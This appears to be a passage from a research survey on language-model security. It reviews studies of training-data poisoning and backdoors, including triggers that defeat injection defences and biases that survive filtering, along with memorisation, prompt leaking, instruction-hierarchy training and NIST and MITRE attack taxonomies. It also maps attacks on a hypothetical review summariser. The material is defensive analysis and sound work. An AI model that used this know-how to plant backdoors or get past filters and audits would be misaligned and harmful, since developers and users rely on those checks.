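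The backdoor didn't take hold in any model with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

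In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success.

However, gibberish is easy to teach and measure. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more complex backdoors, such as ones that bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data, since the largest model it tested was much smaller than frontier models.

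Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic instruction tuning and safety training. Even if such training removes backdoors, Jatmo wouldn't benefit, because it starts from a base model that has had neither. In a side experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and it weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. Training on Jatmo's 400 examples is far shorter, so it might well leave a backdoor in place.

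Anthropic still considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the defence was finished first, and the attacker could then study it.

### Poisoned examples for one task

Poisoning can also work without a trigger phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples of 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a different task. In the main test, that task was writing a poem from a title, and all ten poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a country or a year.

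Afterwards, the models put the attacker's choice into 38.8% of their poems, averaged over 16 versions of the attack. Under the most successful version for each model, 11 of the 12 models did so in more than 70% of their poems. On other tasks, the models mentioned it less than 0.5% of the time on average. Their scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the attack.

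These rates may not carry over to a single-task model. The ten poisoned poems were the only poems in the training data, so no clean example contradicted them. In the shop's dataset, every example would be a review summary, and several hundred honest ones would train the model to summarise accurately.

### A compromised teacher

An attacker who can't tamper with a single-task model's training data might still poison the data used to train its teacher, the larger model whose answers it learns from. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 poisoned examples to a teacher's instruction-tuning data, 0.25% of the total. The teacher then gave biased answers on the chosen task 69.4% of the time, and a student model trained on its answers did so 76.9% of the time. In one example, a student summarises a complaint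 about broken glass and ends by recommending an invented shop.

This closely resembles Jatmo with a compromised teacher, and clean reviews would not prevent it. The automatic filters that Chaudhari and colleagues tried were inadequate. A person might do better, since someone who found the same shop in seven of ten summaries would probably become suspicious.

Reading the answers may not reveal a bias planted in them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer in which their filters found a reference to the subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they and the teacher came from different model families.

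None of the 11 data-level defences tested stopped the attack consistently. In one test, a filtering model was told exactly how the attack worked and still removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples. A GPT-4.1 student trained on the filtered data named Reagan in 64% of its answers about its favourites. The rate was 80% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data.

The attacker in this study had a great deal of control, since every training example in the main tests came from the biased teacher. Success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, whereas in the 250-document study it depended on the number of poisoned examples. This is possibly because honest answers dilute a general preference, while clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the backdoor. If so, the shop could add honest examples to weaken a slant,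 but this wouldn't weaken a triggered backdoor.

Open-ended questions also passed on the preference much more strongly than questions with few reasonable answers did. A classifier trained on one-word labels would therefore probably pick up less of it than a summariser would.

### Poisoning that makes injection easier

Poisoned training can also make a model obey more injections. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used preference optimisation, which SecAlign uses to resist injections, to teach models to prefer the answer to an injected instruction. They trained on 100 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. They scored injections from 0 to 1, giving credit when the model did the injected task and not its own.

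For Llama 3 8B, the average score over 49 pairs of tasks was 0.37 after clean training and 0.70 after poisoned training. The score for Falcon, a less capable model, rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. Scores on general tests hardly changed. The attack needed no fixed trigger, and the poisoned models became more vulnerable to kinds of injection that the training hadn't included. A teacher with this weakness would follow more of the instructions hidden in the shop's past reviews.

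Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, combined injection with a trigger. This is a different team from the one behind StruQ and SecAlign. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 instruction-tuning examples, then gave the resulting models StruQ or SecAlign training. In a phishing test with 500 cases, injections succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger |
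|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

A developer who tested the SecAlign models only with ordinary injections would have thought them almost perfectly secure. The defence training presumably never included the trigger, so it did not teach the models to stop responding to it. Chen, Li and colleagues did not test Jatmo. Its models do not go through instruction tuning, so an attacker would have to plant the trigger in the base model's training text or the developer's own examples.

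### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Some attackers want to read the training data rather than change it. The shop's reviews are public, so extracting them would do little harm, but another company might train a summariser on customers' emails or medical notes.

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses a common test of memorisation. The test gives the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and lets it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. The example counts as memorised if the model's next 20 tokens match the original exactly. This strict test can miss text that would appear if an attacker sampled many continuations.

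Small private datasets are especially exposed because developers usually train on them several times. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples, for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model performed best. A developer who trains until the results stop improving may therefore have a model that can reproduce some of its training examples.

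In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a private detail must appear before an attacker can recover it. They put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a training set, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained a model on it for three epochs. The attacker knew the text that came before each detail and could only query the finished model. The table gives the lowest number of copies tested at which the attacker recovered at least half of the details. "Clipping" limits how much each example can change the model.

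| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10 | 50 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 20 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 50 |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Not reached | Not reached |

A phone number in an email signature could easily appear ten times in the training data. But the test favoured the attacker, since part of the training taught the models to output personal details. If a stranger sends the start of an email to a summariser, it should return a summary, unless it continues the text instead. However, the tested models were small, and Slack and Al Moubayed found that larger models tend to memorise more.

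*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA, a lighter method, are highly resistant to extraction. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect private details that repeat.

Fine-tuning can also bring out text from a model's earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its alignment and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. A base model has no such alignment, so a Jatmo model that slipped back into free continuation might recite memorised text unrelated to its task.

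### Prompt leaking is a separate problem

In prompt leaking, an attacker gets an application to reveal its hidden system prompt. The model reads that prompt every time it runs, so it can repeat the text without having memorised it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked their prompts. Where developers couldn't confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only if at least seven of ten attempts produced consistent text and two reviewers agreed. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions meant to prevent leaks. Every leaked prompt exposed how the application worked, and 1.6% contained secrets such as API keys, which can let strangers use a service at the developer's expense.

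A Jatmo model receives no prompt when it runs, so it has none to repeat. Piet and colleagues say that their defence covers prompt leaking, although they tested only attempts to hijack the output. A secret in the original prompt could still reach the model through the teacher's training answers. If the teacher mentioned a discount code, for example, the new model might learn it. The developer could not then remove the code by editing the prompt and would probably have to retrain the model.

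### Vetting, duplicates and differential privacy

Vetting is more practical for a single-task model than for most others, because an employee can read 400 examples, unlike billions of tokens of web text. The employee could compare each of the teacher's answers with its source and discard any that look suspicious. This takes staff time and leaves less data, and it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

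Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend also auditing the finished model. In their tests with direct questions, an AI judge flagged every model that had an ordinary hidden preference, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

Removing duplicates takes little effort and reduces memorisation, since models reproduce repeated passages much more often. However, a search for identical emails won't find a phone number repeated in ten different ones. The developer could mask all phone numbers instead, but a model that needs to report them would then do its job worse. Stopping training early also helps. Slack and Al Moubayed stopped when the model's continuations began to share too many short phrases with the originals, which reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

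Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by only a limited amount. The usual method clips each example's effect on the model, then adds random noise to hide what remains.

With this method, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the private details from any of the four models, even at 50 copies. The method's formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. They set its strength, $\varepsilon$, to 5, where lower is stricter. Apart from a small allowance for failure, one example can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most $e^5$, or about 148. For a detail that appears in 50 examples, the limit grows to $e^{250}$, which gives no real protection. The attacks they tried failed at 50 copies, but the guarantee doesn't rule out that another attack could succeed.

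A developer could extend the guarantee to everything one customer wrote, but this would usually require more noise. Noise already made the models worse at their tasks, though how much worse depended on the model. Noise also tends to do more damage when there are fewer examples to average it out. Noor and colleagues trained on more than 83,000 examples, so a developer with 400, as in Jatmo, would probably lose more quality for the same guarantee.

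## Does protection against one attack carry over to the others?

Designers usually test a defence only against the attack they built it to stop. A developer also needs to know what it does to the rest. Let $r_j(M)$ be the success rate of attack $j$ on a model $M$, and let $M_d$ be the same model after defence $d$. The side effect on attack $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = r_j(M_d) - r_j(M)$$

A negative value means the defence also helps against attack $j$, zero means it makes no difference, and a positive value means it makes the attack easier.

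Training a model to resist prompt injection could plausibly help against other attacks, have no effect on them, or make the model more vulnerable to them. Injections and jailbreaks both use instructions that the model should not follow, so training against one might help with the other. A reworded review contains no instruction, so the same training might not help against it. Training also changes weights that the model uses for other purposes, so it could weaken the model's refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does.

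### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tries to defend against several attacks with one principle, that a model should give text different privileges depending on its source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message and then the output of tools, such as web pages. The paper compares language models to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine, a problem that operating systems fixed by giving programs different privileges.

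This approach lets the model follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, whereas StruQ trains a model to ignore every instruction in the data. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for one dollar.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. In narrow jobs such as summarising, the researchers treated every instruction in the user's text as a conflict.

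They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. They left out jailbreak data to test whether the protection carried over. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, and resistance to system message extraction rose by 63%.

The jailbreak tests did measure limits that the provider had trained into the model. Each test combined a known jailbreak with an unsafe request, and GPT-4 judged whether the model refused. But the ranking can't explain the gain, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message, where a model that followed only the ranking would have obeyed them.

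The training may instead have made the model warier of text that looks like an attack. Some examples taught it to refuse when a user tells it that it is now a bot that will do anything, a common way to begin a jailbreak, so the training data was not quite free of jailbreaks. The trained model also refused more often when the researchers combined jailbreak wording with harmless requests. Wariness of familiar wording could help against published jailbreaks but do little against new ones. The researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

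### What IH-Challenge trained and tested

OpenAI researchers returned to the idea in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. They define the hierarchy by starting with $\mathcal{B}_0$, the set of all possible responses, and working down the ranks. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, then

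$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it. No response can satisfy both instructions, so the model disregards the user's.

A jailbreak can succeed without breaking this hierarchy. If no higher-ranked message forbids giving instructions for making a weapon, $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ still contains responses that give them, and the user's request takes effect.

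The training tasks are simple, so that a failure shows that the model resolved a conflict badly, not that the problem was hard. Many set a single rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in valid JSON, a standard data format. Others combine two to six rules. Some ask the model to classify a message or extract something from it in a strict format, as a single-task model would. The rest are harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. A short program marks every answer, so the team left out jailbreaks, which no program could mark objectively.

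For each task, an attacking model writes a message that conflicts with the rule, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it. The attacks therefore get harder as the model improves. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 people to attack the models on the same types of task, with bonuses for success and as many revisions as they liked:

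| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check of each answer | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers also made more attempts per task against the trained model, 52 on average compared with 33, so their lower success rate isn't due to less effort. However, when an attacking model learned by reinforcement learning, its success rate against the trained model started low and climbed throughout the attacker's training.

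The protection carried over to injections hidden in tool output. On OpenAI's own test, the share of injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, though the attacks were static. On a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

It is less clear whether the protection carries over to jailbreaks. In a test called Tutor Jailbreak, the prompt contains the secret answer to a maths question, and the user tries to get the model to reveal it. The model's score rose from 0.96 to 0.99 when the rule against revealing the answer was in the system message, and from 0.97 to 0.99 when it was in the developer's message. The original model already passed nearly every case, so there was little room for improvement. Despite the test's name, these attacks are prompt injections by the Jatmo paper's definition, because the developer set the rule in the prompt.

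Guo and colleagues come closer to testing whether protection carries over. In difficult conversations typical of ChatGPT, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But they had put a written safety policy in the system message. They compared the trained model using this policy against the original model with and without it. They report no result for the trained model without the policy, which would show whether the limits trained into the model had become harder to break.

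If a model follows its prompt reliably, providers can still use this finding by stating safety limits in the prompt as well as training them into the model. A Jatmo model can't benefit, because it receives no prompt.

A model can also become safer by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When the team trained the model without the harmless requests that look forbidden, its safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Even when trained on all the tasks, the model did slightly worse than the original in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

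### Where the hierarchy fails

A single score does not distinguish between kinds of failure. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used the reasoning that models write before they answer to find where each failure began. A model may overlook or misstate the relevant instruction, notice both instructions but follow the wrong one, or reason correctly and then give an answer that breaks the rule. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in an outline of its instructions.

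When a user tried to extract a secret or override a safeguard in the system message, most of Qwen3.6's failures came from choosing the wrong instruction, while most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were wrong answers after correct reasoning. With simpler rules about format and wording, the two open models in the study overlooked the system message more often as the conversation grew longer. A language model classified the failures, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer.

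In an experiment by Kariyappa and Suh, how often Gemma 4 followed its instructions depended heavily on the length of the conversation. They told the model to respond only in English, added harmless conversation, and then asked for a reply in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one exchange in between, but never when there were eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the last request conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right.

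This suggests that protection can carry over only so far, since training a model to notice hidden instructions would do little if it already notices them and still answers wrongly. Checking the finished draft can catch that error. When models reviewed and rewrote their own drafts, they broke the format and wording rules 81% to 99% less often. Against adaptive attacks on GPT-5.3, though, reviewing drafts reduced successful attacks by 30%, compared with 45% for checking the input for conflicts.

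### Resisting one kind of change but not another

Protection may not carry over even between attacks of the same type. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied this in image classifiers, where a perturbation is a small change to the input. They proved that in one simple case, no classifier can resist two particular kinds of perturbation at once.

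Suppose an input belongs to class $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. It has one strong feature, $x_0$, which usually equals $y$, and $d = 10{,}000$ weak features, each with a mean of $y\eta$ and a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta = 0.02$. One attacker may shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.04. The other concentrates its changes on fewer features and may choose any of them, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 2.

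A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is safe from the thin change, since 0.04 is too small to flip the sign of $+1$, but the concentrated change can turn $+1$ into $-1$ and reverse the answer. A classifier that adds up the weak features gets an average total of $+200$ for the positive class, with a standard deviation of 100, and is right about 98% of the time. The concentrated change can lower that total by only 2, but the thin change lowers it by 400, to an average of $-200$.

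A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help. A thin change to a positive input leaves the strong feature positive and makes the weak ones look negative. A concentrated change to a negative input can produce exactly the same pattern. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong. If $R_{\text{thin}}$ and $R_{\text{conc}}$ are its error rates under the two attacks, then

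$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{thin}} + R_{\text{conc}}\right) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than giving every input the same label.

Real images aren't built this way, and Tramèr and Boneh say their case doesn't necessarily mean such errors are inevitable in practice. But they found a milder form of the trade-off in classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. Training on several kinds of perturbation usually led to 5% to 10% more errors than training on each kind alone. One model trained on three kinds of noise seemed to resist them all, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that didn't use its gradients. They also showed that an attacker can gain by combining a small rotation with a little noise, so even a model that resists each change separately may not be safe.

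Text classifiers give similar, though less tidy, results. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a spam filter trained to resist inserted characters with one trained on the full range of attacks. The first filter was at most 2.3 percentage points behind on five other attacks similar to character insertion, but it was 4.0 points behind on reordered text and 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. Homoglyphs are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes.

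Tamber and colleagues found another gap in models that score text, including those that rank search results. Training these models against word swaps, or against small changes to the numbers that represent words, didn't reliably protect them when an unrelated sentence was added to a passage, or when the user's search query was copied into an irrelevant passage to make it rank higher. These additions contain no instructions, so they aren't prompt injections.

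Training on several methods together worked better. In some cases it gave more protection against an attack than training on that attack alone, and it also improved the models' ordinary rankings. The trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh found with images therefore doesn't seem to apply to every kind of model.

Some evidence also suggests that protection carries over between text attacks. In *destroR* (2025), Bangla text classifiers trained against one attack also resisted others better. Those trained on all five attacks did best, though the strongest attack still succeeded against them 51.7% of the time. The study gives no results for classifiers without adversarial training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

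None of these experiments tested whether a classifier that resists altered words also resists hidden instructions or jailbreaks.

### When a defence raises another risk

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects on a larger scale in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. Their method, CrossRiskEval, measures nine risks before and after a defence, three each for safety, social bias and privacy. These include failing to refuse harmful instructions, wrongly refusing harmless ones, and revealing email addresses from the training data.

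The team tested 32 defended models. They made 18 of these by applying six defences to each of three base models, and took the other 14 from researchers who had already published them. They ran each model five times with different random seeds and calculated the relative change in every risk $k$ that the defence didn't target:

$$\text{RCR}_k = \frac{\bar{P}_k^{\text{post}} - \bar{P}_k^{\text{pre}}}{\bar{P}_k^{\text{pre}}} \times 100\%$$

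Here $\bar{P}_k$ is the average risk score over the five runs. A relative change can look large when the starting risk is tiny, so the team left the smallest cases out of its totals. It counted a change as significant if a standard statistical test showed that random variation between runs alone had less than a 5% chance of producing a change at least that large.

Of the 166 remaining comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant side effect:

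| Defended models | Raised another risk | Lowered another risk |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own, defended for safety | 9 | 17 |
| Team's own, defended against bias | 22 | 8 |
| Team's own, defended for privacy | 11 | 12 |
| Published by other researchers | 41 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 45 |

Half of the comparisons showed a rise in some other risk. In one of the larger cases, a small Llama model failed to refuse 37% of harmful instructions before a privacy defence was added and 50% afterwards. Among the team's own models, though, safety defences lowered other risks about twice as often as they raised them, so a defence doesn't always make a model worse in some other way.

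Some of the statistically significant effects are small. One privacy defence raised a model's agreement with stereotypes by only 2.3%. The five runs used the same defended model and the same questions, so a significant result means the change is larger than the randomness in the model's answers. It doesn't mean the change would reappear after retraining or with different questions. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 166, so it can't explain most of the findings.

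To test whether fine-tuning for any purpose could have caused these changes, Meng and colleagues took four cases and trained the same base models on school maths for a similar number of steps. In two cases, the maths training lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised the risk by less than the defence had. For example, a bias defence increased one model's failure to refuse harmful instructions by 56%, while maths training increased it by 20%. The defences themselves probably caused some of the increase in risk, at least in these cases.

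The side effects were hard to predict. The same preference training for safety worsened one model's judgements about privacy by 28% and improved those of two others by 9% and 3%. The effect also depended on the test. One published safety defence made no difference when researchers asked the model directly for private information, but with the defence in place, an attack designed to extract email addresses succeeded 60% more often.

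The proposed remedy works on individual neurons, the units of calculation inside a model. Meng and colleagues first looked for neurons that influenced both the targeted risk and the one that had risen. They raised and lowered each neuron's activity to find those that reduced one risk while increasing the other. Then they repeated the defence training with these neurons' weights frozen at their original values.

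They tried this in five cases, freezing between 52 and 165 neurons. It reversed 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in risk. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. For the small Llama model, the share of harmful instructions it failed to refuse fell from 50% to 42%, still above the 37% measured before the defence. All five defences still met their original targets.

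To use this remedy, a developer must already know which other risk has risen, because the search for neurons starts from that risk. The five cases also don't show that freezing neurons to fix one side effect leaves the remaining risks unchanged.

CrossRiskEval does not cover injection defences, adversarial rewording or external filters. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, as does one of the safety defences in CrossRiskEval, but it trains on different pairs of answers. We can't infer from these results whether SecAlign makes jailbreaks easier or harder, but they are a good reason to measure it.

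### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured a model's vulnerability to both jailbreaks and adversarial examples before and after hardening it against prompt injection. Several similar studies measure something else.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retests StruQ and SecAlign on a wider range of tasks and finds that they resist existing attacks less well than their developers had reported. It measures answer quality and successful injections, but not jailbreaks. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) presents an attack that uses copies of a model saved at different points during defence training. The researchers also tried jailbreaks, but on a separate model they had fine-tuned on safety examples, not on the models hardened against injection.

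Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 on a hierarchy of instructions with five ranks. The highest rank holds the platform's safety rules, which are written into the prompt. When ranks conflicted, the model followed the higher one 24.5% of the time before training and 83.8% after the most successful version of the training. The researchers also tested injections, unnecessary refusals and general usefulness, but they did not include a standard jailbreak test without the written rules. They warn that the method is not a complete defence against attackers.

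The result for jailbreaks is missing. Hardening could make the model more cautious, as may have happened with the instruction hierarchy, or it could weaken the model's refusals.

Counting refusals wouldn't distinguish these outcomes from a general tendency to refuse. Bolliger and Jäger trained one version without a component that labels every token with its rank. It still followed the higher rank 67.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the matching version with the component. But it refused 57.6% of harmless requests, up from 2.4%. Although few people would want to use that version, it might do very well on a jailbreak test that rewards every refusal.

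The evidence on whether single-task models resist adversarial examples is indirect. Like Jatmo's models, the classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked had no instruction tuning, and short strings of added text still misled many of them. This suggests that removing a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't make it read a review more reliably. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing a Jatmo model with an instruction-tuned model on the same reworded reviews.

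## How do researchers map the attack surface that remains?

An application's attack surface is all the ways an attacker can make it fail. A developer who has installed an injection defence needs to know which of those ways are still open. A list of well-known attacks helps, but it leaves out any that nobody has named yet. Researchers therefore also sort attacks by who the attacker is, whether the attack comes during training or in use, what the attacker can see or change, and what gets damaged. The damage may be to correct answers, secrets, availability (whether the system works when people need it) or limits on misuse. A developer who works through the combinations may find an attack that nobody on the team had thought of.

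### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), first separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then describes attackers mainly by their access. For generative AI, an attacker with "query access" can send inputs to the model, and one with "resource control" can change documents or web pages that the model will read. An attacker with "training data control" can add or alter training examples, and one with "model control" can change the model itself. The attacker's knowledge of the model is considered separately from this access.

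The taxonomy divides damage into availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it was designed to produce. Misuse is listed only for generative systems, because it means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI organised by the steps of an attack. Each step has a goal, called a tactic, and the methods of reaching it are called techniques. Inside Job's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists making adversarial examples and training a substitute model under "resource development", prompt injection and data poisoning under "initial access", and misclassification and denial of service under "impact". A single attack can involve several tactics. For example, a rival might practise on a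 substitute model (resource development), post a hidden instruction (initial access) and get a false summary published (impact).

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the ATLAS catalogue had 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025. That release also began to record how much evidence there is for each technique, with "feasible", for example, meaning that it has worked in research. This differs from a success rate, because an attack that works 90% of the time in a laboratory may never have been used against a real company. The catalogue has kept growing, and MITRE (2026) credits one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies.

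The two schemes divide the same attacks differently. ATLAS lists prompt injection and jailbreaks separately, as a post on DEV Community notes, while NIST counts a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. Adversarial examples are harder to place, because NIST calls these attacks evasion and indexes them only under predictive AI. A film-review classifier made with Jatmo fits there well enough, since Vassilev and colleagues accept that generative models can do predictive tasks. But a summariser is generative, and the generative index has no entry for rewording a favourable review until the model misreads it. A developer who used that index as a checklist could miss the attack.

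### The review summariser, one attacker at a time

Suppose the shop has built its review summariser with Jatmo and publishes a new summary whenever reviews change. The rival seller can write a review and read the new summary. In NIST's terms, the rival has resource control and very little knowledge of the model. That is enough to attack the summary's accuracy with a hidden instruction, reworded praise or an invented complaint. The rival could also attack availability with text that makes the model write nonsense or run for a long time.

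An ordinary shopper cannot send the model requests, and so cannot jailbreak it. If the shop lets shoppers paste in their own text to summarise, they would have query access to a model with no safety training, and could also try to make it recite private text from its training examples.

Other attackers act before the model exists. One is the rival, whose past reviews the shop uses for training. Others include the suppliers of the teacher and base models, and the people who wrote the web text those models learned from.

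NIST's list also includes copying the model, an attack that is easy to overlook. An attacker normally copies a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. The shop's rival may not need to send any, because each product page shows both the reviews and their summary. These are pairs $(D_i, F(D_i))$, the same kind of data Jatmo trains on. Piet and colleagues needed only ten real examples for their review summariser to match its teacher, so a rival could probably build a fair imitation from a few dozen pages.

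The copy has little value in itself, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks. The rival could test thousands of reworded reviews on the copy before posting the best one. Nobody seems to have tested how many reviews that fool the copy would also fool the original.

These four questions can miss differences that matter for injection defences. The answers to all four are the same for the rival's hidden order, reworded praise and invented complaint, yet Jatmo is designed to stop only the hidden order. The questions cover the attacker's position but not what the attack exploits inside the model, which is what the defence works on.

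NIST lists planting false passages in a database as one technique of indirect prompt injection, and fine-tuning a model for a single task as one of the remedies. A reader of both lists might conclude that a single-task model resists false passages, but there is no reason to expect that it does.

A useful map has to list attacks separately when they exploit different weaknesses. In the following table, "untouched" means that nothing in Jatmo's design counters the attack. "Never measured" means that the design might affect the attack, but no published test on a Jatmo model seems to show how much.

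| Attack | Attacker | Damage | Status with Jatmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden order from a fixed list | Rival posting a review | Correct answers | Blocked in the original tests (under 0.5% succeeded) |
| Hidden order in many prepared wordings | Rival posting a review | Correct answers | Reduced (10% to 25% succeeded in the retest) |
| Hidden order revised after each failure | Rival posting a review | Correct answers | Never measured |
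| Reworded praise | Rival posting a review | Correct answers | Untouched by design |
| Invented complaint | Rival posting a review | Correct answers | Untouched by design |
| Text that makes the model write nonsense | Rival posting a review | Availability | Untouched by design |
| Text that raises computing costs | Rival posting a review | Availability, the shop's budget | Never measured |
| Request for harmful text | User who can submit text | Limits on misuse | Untouched by design |
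| Recovering private training text | User who can submit text | Secrets | Never measured |
| Asking for the hidden prompt | User who can submit text | Secrets | Never measured, but the model receives no prompt |
| Copying the model | Anyone who reads the product pages | Secrets | Untouched by design |
| Hidden orders in past reviews | Rival who posted before training | Correct answers | Never measured |
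| Biased teacher | Teacher's supplier, or someone who poisoned its data | Correct answers | Untouched by design |
| Backdoor in the base model | Its supplier, or an author of its training text | Correct answers, availability | Untouched by design |

Some rows describe more serious threats than others. Any competitor with an account can invent a complaint, but very few people could plant a backdoor in a base model, and this shop would then have to choose that model. The status column also depends on the application, since a classifier restricted to its permitted labels can't publish nonsense or harmful text.

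### Denial of service

MITRE distinguishes between attacks that stop a service and attacks that make it expensive to run. In *Denial of AI Service*, the attacker floods a system with requests until it slows down or fails. This is easier with AI than with most software because the specialised hardware is costly and overloads quickly. In *Cost Harvesting*, the attacker tries to run up the victim's bill, and the service may keep working.

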